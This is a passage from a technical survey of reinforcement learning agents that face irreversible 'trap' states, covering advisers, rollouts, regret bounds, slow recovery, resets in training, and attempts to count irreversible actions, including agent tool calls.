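A helper that does not know what to do can still be useful if it can try things for the agent. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent specify a policy and request a rollout, a trial run of that policy. In worlds A and B, a one-step rollout of "press *b*" would show whether *b* stops the machine. For a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T and requests only about log *T* rollout steps. In grid-world experiments, it outperformed UCRL and R-Max, another standard algorithm that explores optimistically.

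These rates are far better than those for infinite state spaces, but they also depend on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that this makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in the worst case. The rollouts also require a spare machine or an accurate simulator, to avoid wrecking the real machine. Kosoy's method is meant for tasks such as surgery and spaceflight, where a simulator may not reproduce every relevant detail.

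| Method | Environments | Condition on the helper | Guarantee on reward | Help used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finitely many hypotheses, each a finite MDP | never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | scaled regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) against the best policy | about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | a large class of multichain MDPs | can run any policy the agent names | active regret of order √T | about log T rollout steps |
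| Mentee | all computable environments | safe enough to be trusted with exploration | at least the adviser's value from the current position, in the limit | probability of deferring tends to 0 |
| Plaut and colleagues | infinite MDPs with a measure of similarity | fixed policy from a known, learnable class | regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the adviser | same order as the regret |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | all computable environments | never causes the event to be avoided | nearly the best adviser's value from all but about T^(2/3) positions | share of steps tends to 0 |

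The orders leave out logarithms and other factors that do not depend on *T* or γ.

### Finding an adviser who avoids the traps

Most of these methods need an adviser who already avoids the traps. A critic could say that they replace the problem of learning about traps with the problem of finding such an adviser. Kosoy answers that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish, and the difficulty is getting it into the agent. This is convincing for surgery and driving, but it helps little with a task that nobody has yet done safely.

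However, the adviser does not need to identify the traps, because the conditions concern only what the adviser does. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, not because they recognise the danger. A driver who always takes the main road home never falls through the ice on a nearby lake, even if she does not know the lake is there. If an adviser can recognise danger as it arises, Cohen and colleagues prefer to let it block individual actions, since this interferes less with a successful agent.

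But habit protects the adviser only in familiar situations. Kosoy's adviser has to act safely in every state, including states it would never have reached on its own. If the agent drives onto the ice and then asks for help, the driver's record on the main road is no evidence that she knows what to do. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own guarantee, because each adviser takes over in a situation that other policies have created.

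Kosoy's conditions also require that the adviser never enter a trap, even by mistake. An adviser who enters a trap once in a thousand requests has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within a hundred. Including such mistakes in the agent's hypotheses would make the problem worse, because the agent treats an action as safe if the adviser might take it. If the adviser might take any action by mistake, the agent would treat every action as safe.

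Plaut, Zhu and Russell handle imperfect advisers differently, by bounding how much more dangerous the agent is than its adviser, whatever the adviser's own record. They add that a high-stakes application should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That is sensible, but it means they accept the critic's point for tasks where nobody knows how to stay safe.

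*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) acknowledges that even a good adviser may be too expensive to consult on a large scale. Its agent has no adviser but can abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others, and it acts cautiously when an input looks unfamiliar. Its regret is sublinear when the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, with a bound that depends on how often they are far from anything familiar. If every input is that far away, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting would be beneficial, and sublinear regret is again impossible.

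## Slow recovery, finite time and real environments

An agent needs a good prior, a transition graph or an adviser only if its mistakes can be permanent. Researchers disagree about how to define such mistakes, called traps, and about how many of the tasks people give learning agents contain them. Under Kosoy's test, a mistake is a trap only if it lowers the best achievable long-run average reward, so a mistake that takes a thousand years to undo does not count.

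### A machine that almost never restarts

Suppose the stopped machine restarts with probability one in a million per step, whatever the agent does. The MDP is then communicating, so it has no traps. An agent that presses *b* at the first step waits a million steps on average for the restart. If it makes no other mistake, its expected loss compares as follows with the loss on a machine that never restarts.

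| Steps so far | Loss if the machine can restart | Loss if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

After 10,000 steps the two losses differ by only half a per cent. The gap becomes large only after the agent has run for many times the average wait.

A discounted agent with a short horizon has almost the same reason to avoid a stopped state whether or not the machine can restart. With γ = 0.999, the scaled value of the running state is 1, while that of the stopped state is 0.001 if the machine can restart and 0 if it cannot. If the machine can restart, the stopped state's value rises to 0.5 when γ is 1 − 10⁻⁶ and to 0.99 when γ is 1 − 10⁻⁸. An agent that cares only about gain has no reason to avoid a single visit to a stopped state that can restart.

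### When the guarantees start to matter

Now put such a state into an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, where every other trip is short. The diameter *D* is then about a million. The regret bound for UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, is of order DS√(AT). The bound is informative only when it is below *T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires

T > D² × S² × A = 4 × 10¹⁴

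The matching calculation for the lower bound, √(DSAT), gives

T > D × S × A = 4 × 10⁷

At one step per second, the first of these step counts would take about 13 million years and the second about 15 months. Including the constant and the logarithm, and allowing a 5 per cent chance of failure, raises the first to about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. The second is only a rough guide, because the theorem it comes from requires at least ten actions.

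If the agent can enter a true trap, the diameter is infinite and the UCRL2 bound never becomes informative. For an agent that will run for a year, a bound that becomes informative only after 4 × 10¹⁴ steps is no more useful. But these figures are for the hardest environments with a given diameter. On the two-button machine, the expected loss is only about a million, however long the agent runs.

Newer algorithms reduce the delay only under certain conditions. If the bad state gives no reward and the others allow an average of 1, the bias span is also about a million. By Zamir and colleagues' formulas, the regret bound needs an extra term of order 4 × 10¹³ if the agent does not know the span, whereas 4 × 10⁸ is enough if it does. Boone and Zhang achieve the best possible growth rate of regret without this knowledge, but their theorem requires *T* to be at least the fifth power of the span,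 which is 10³⁰ steps here.

### Mistakes that are almost traps

Kosoy finds such bounds unsatisfactory because the worst possible mistake determines the guarantee. She proposes treating damaging but reversible mistakes as "quasi-traps", which resemble traps over short timescales, and applying her expanding safety envelope to them. The agent would first explore actions it knows are easy to reverse, then use what it learned to decide which others it could try.

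If this lets the agent avoid the bad state altogether, and the other nine states have a diameter of 10, the UCRL2 calculation for those nine gives 10² × 9² × 4 = 32,400 steps, or nine hours at one step per second, instead of 13 million years. Kosoy hopes for guarantees that depend on how common irreversible and nearly irreversible departures from the optimal path are. She expects such guarantees to imply faster learning, including learning within a single episode, which she thinks systems such as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, lack.

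In this example, however, the whole saving comes from the agent's prior knowledge. The lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues still applies to an agent that knows only the numbers of states and actions, so such an agent cannot have a nine-hour guarantee that holds in every environment with a diameter of a million.

### The price of slow recovery

Defenders of the standard theory can reply that it already accounts for slow recovery. The diameter appears in the regret bound, so the bound is weak for an environment with a nearly inescapable state. The bias span, which Bartlett and Tewari use, accounts for slow recovery more accurately. If the agent needs a million steps to leave the bad state but earns 0.9999 per step there instead of 1, it loses only 100 in total. The span is then also 100, and the best possible rate, √(sp × SAT), falls below *T* after about 4,000 steps.

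A small pilot experiment supports this reply. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learner whose margins of error depend on the diameter with one whose margins depend on the span. With the diameter fixed at 27.3, the span-based learner's advantage generally grew as the span shrank, over 24 runs of 40,000 steps. However, this diameter is far below a million.

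The theory also partly addresses Kosoy's complaint about the worst mistake. Boone and Zhang list UCRL3 among earlier results, and its bound uses a separate "local diameter" for each state. The full diameter appears only as an added constant and does not multiply the part that grows with *T*. A nearly inescapable state therefore matters mainly at states where an action might lead to it.

The span becomes a poor guide when recovery goes from slow to impossible. For a machine that restarts with probability ε per step, the span is 1/ε, so it grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 it drops to zero, because the whole loss is then a loss of gain. Fruit and colleagues give an example with a similar jump, in which a better state is hard to reach and the span is 1/ε for every positive ε but only 1/2 when ε is zero. In a run of a million steps, an agent has almost no chance of telling ε = 10⁻¹²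 from zero. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, argue that multichain MDPs require both the span and a second number that measures time in transient states, even though their agent can sample any state from a simulator.

Stating the time limit resolves part of the dispute. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's degree of reversibility within *K* steps as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the original state in that time. For the button that stops the nearly dead machine, this is about 0.001 when *K* is 1,000 and exactly 1 when there is no limit. Which figure is relevant depends on the use, since a designer who knows that the machine will run for a day needs the first and a theorist who studies limits needs the second.

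The remaining technical question is how little an agent has to know in advance to get a guarantee like the one Kosoy wants. A regret theorem for her safety envelope, with conditions a designer could check, would answer much of it.

### Agents that get stuck where escape is possible

The diameter measures the time to escape under the fastest policy, but a learner may not know that policy. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) show how much this can matter in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They ran four common deep reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots, without resets, in runs of 3 million steps. They chose or altered the tasks so that the environments were weakly communicating.

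In one task, a humanoid robot starts lying down and has to stand up. In a typical run, its torso stayed within a small range of low positions for a long time. The agent could have left this region but did not explore enough to do so. Wan and colleagues then reset the environment to a starting state at random, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.0001 per step. Taking a random policy's reward rate as zero, the final reward rate was 35 per cent higher with these resets for one algorithm and 201 per cent higher for another. Not every difference in the study was statistically significant, but the resets helped overall.

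Resets also helped for a reason other than escape. In a swimming task, one of the robot's angles could grow without limit, so without resets the agent kept meeting angles it had never seen, while resets kept it near the start. Converting the angles to a fixed range, without any resets, greatly improved three of the four algorithms.

A reset button does not necessarily solve the problem either. When Wan and colleagues let the agents decide when to reset, some did barely better than a random policy, and some did worse. These results show that an agent can stay stuck for most of its training in an environment that satisfies the trap-free assumption. They concern particular algorithms, so they do not show that the environments have long recovery times.

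### Impossible states and broken robots

Whether a real problem contains traps is a separate question from whether it satisfies the formal conditions. Besides the taxi simulation, Fruit and colleagues give two examples of states in the state space that the agent can never reach. One comes from the video game Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. An image of a wall intact except for a hole in the middle is valid, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall.

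Their other example is mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Designers usually describe its state by a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, and allow every combination of the two. But the car can arrive at the left edge only while moving left or standing still. To be moving right there, it would have had to come from beyond the edge. Near the edge, the car also has too little room to reach high speeds to the right.

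Such states are a fault in the description, and they cannot harm the agent because it never enters them. Counting the environments that fail the communicating condition would therefore overstate how many contain a trap.

Some failures, such as a robot breaking itself, are permanent rather than slow to recover from. Plaut and colleagues remark that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Yu and Heidt call irreversibility pervasive in real systems and give steep slopes and damaged components as examples. These examples convincingly show that real traps exist, but neither paper measures how common they are.

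### How resets hide the damage

Most training hides traps because the environment resets after each episode, so an agent that wrecks a machine loses only the rest of that episode. If we treat the reset as an ordinary transition, every state the agent can reach leads back to the start. Fruit and colleagues note that tasks with resets therefore meet their requirement that the agent can return, and they give mountain car, Atari games and the taxi simulation as examples.

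Resets can also teach an agent to accept falls that could damage a real robot. In another set of tasks, Wan and colleagues returned simulated robots to a starting state when they fell or flipped over, and subtracted 10 from the reward. Agents trained with this rule earned more under it than agents trained on the usual episodic versions, because they chose actions that were more rewarding but led to more frequent resets. That is the right solution to the problem as stated, but it would be a poor one for a robot that a fall could break. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that robots are expensive and need maintenance, so their owners want to avoid actions that might break components.

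Experiments without resets can still leave out traps, because researchers choose the tasks. Wan and colleagues excluded Hopper, a one-legged robot that cannot stand up after a fall, from their tasks without resets. They also gave Ant, a four-legged robot, a wider range of leg movement so that it could recover after flipping over. Both choices were reasonable for a study of learning without resets, but tasks selected this way cannot be used to estimate how common traps are.

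Other researchers have studied environments that contain states from which the agent cannot recover. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies robot tasks with few resets, in which the robot can knock a peg off the table or end up on its back. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such states so that the agent can request help instead of wasting time in them.

### Counting irreversible actions

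Counting irreversible actions requires detecting them first. Grinsztajn and colleagues do this by training a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run, shown in random order, came first. If the agent can move freely between two situations, either may come first, so the network can't do better than chance. The change is probably hard to reverse when one situation always precedes the other.

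The method can mistake a habit for an irreversible change, because an agent that always visits the kitchen before the bedroom produces the same pattern as one that passes through a one-way door. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore rely on agents whose behaviour is varied and changes as they learn. Their guarantee also weakens quickly for actions that take many moves to undo. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. If the agent gives every action a probability of at least 0.1, the estimated reversibility must be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to prove that no policy can undo an action within 17 moves.

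The method still worked well in their experiments. On 1,000 Sokoban levels, an agent that received a penalty for transitions that seemed hard to reverse learned to solve every level consistently. In a grid world where walking on grass ruins the grass, another agent learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass during training. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that irreversible transitions were rare in Sokoban, but did not survey how common such transitions are across tasks. Some irreversible pushes are necessary, since the agent may have to push a box against a wall to reach the box's target.

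Later work has mostly refined the definitions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that a fixed time window misses longer ways back and that a single threshold does not suit every situation. It directly estimates the probability of return within *K* steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for at a cost, and those with permanent effects. It assigns each task a "reversibility ratio" ρ and derives that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with an unavoidable cost. With ρ = 0.95, for example, a run of 200 actions contains at least ten such actions on average.

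The closest thing to a large count of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses 998,481 tool calls by agents already in use. A tool call is a single step in which an agent runs code, sends a message or uses other software. About 0.8 per cent of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible calls occurred independently at this rate, a run of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one.

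This figure does not measure how common traps are. A sent email is irreversible but seldom lowers the best result the agent can still achieve. Conversely, a series of steps may do lasting damage even if each looks harmless, and Anthropic could examine the calls only one at a time. Its language model Claude classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and it covers only Anthropic's models.

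The agents in the sample had already been trained, and 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard. Untrained agents are likely to make more irreversible mistakes. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that an untrained Sokoban agent gets irrecoverably stuck many times while exploring at random. No published survey seems to have counted traps across the tasks that researchers give to learning agents, so claims that traps are everywhere and claims that they are rare both rest mainly on examples.

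Researchers could survey tasks in simulators by removing the resets, saving the state before and after each sampled action, and measuring how much average reward a strong agent can collect from each saved state. If the reward from the later state was lower at first but eventually caught up, that would indicate slow recovery. A gap that never closed would suggest a trap, although the agent might also have failed to find the way out, like the humanoid robot on the floor. The sample would have to include actions by beginners as well as by trained agents. Outside a simulator, nobody can restore the state before a crash, so the evidence would have to come from records of accidents and repairs.
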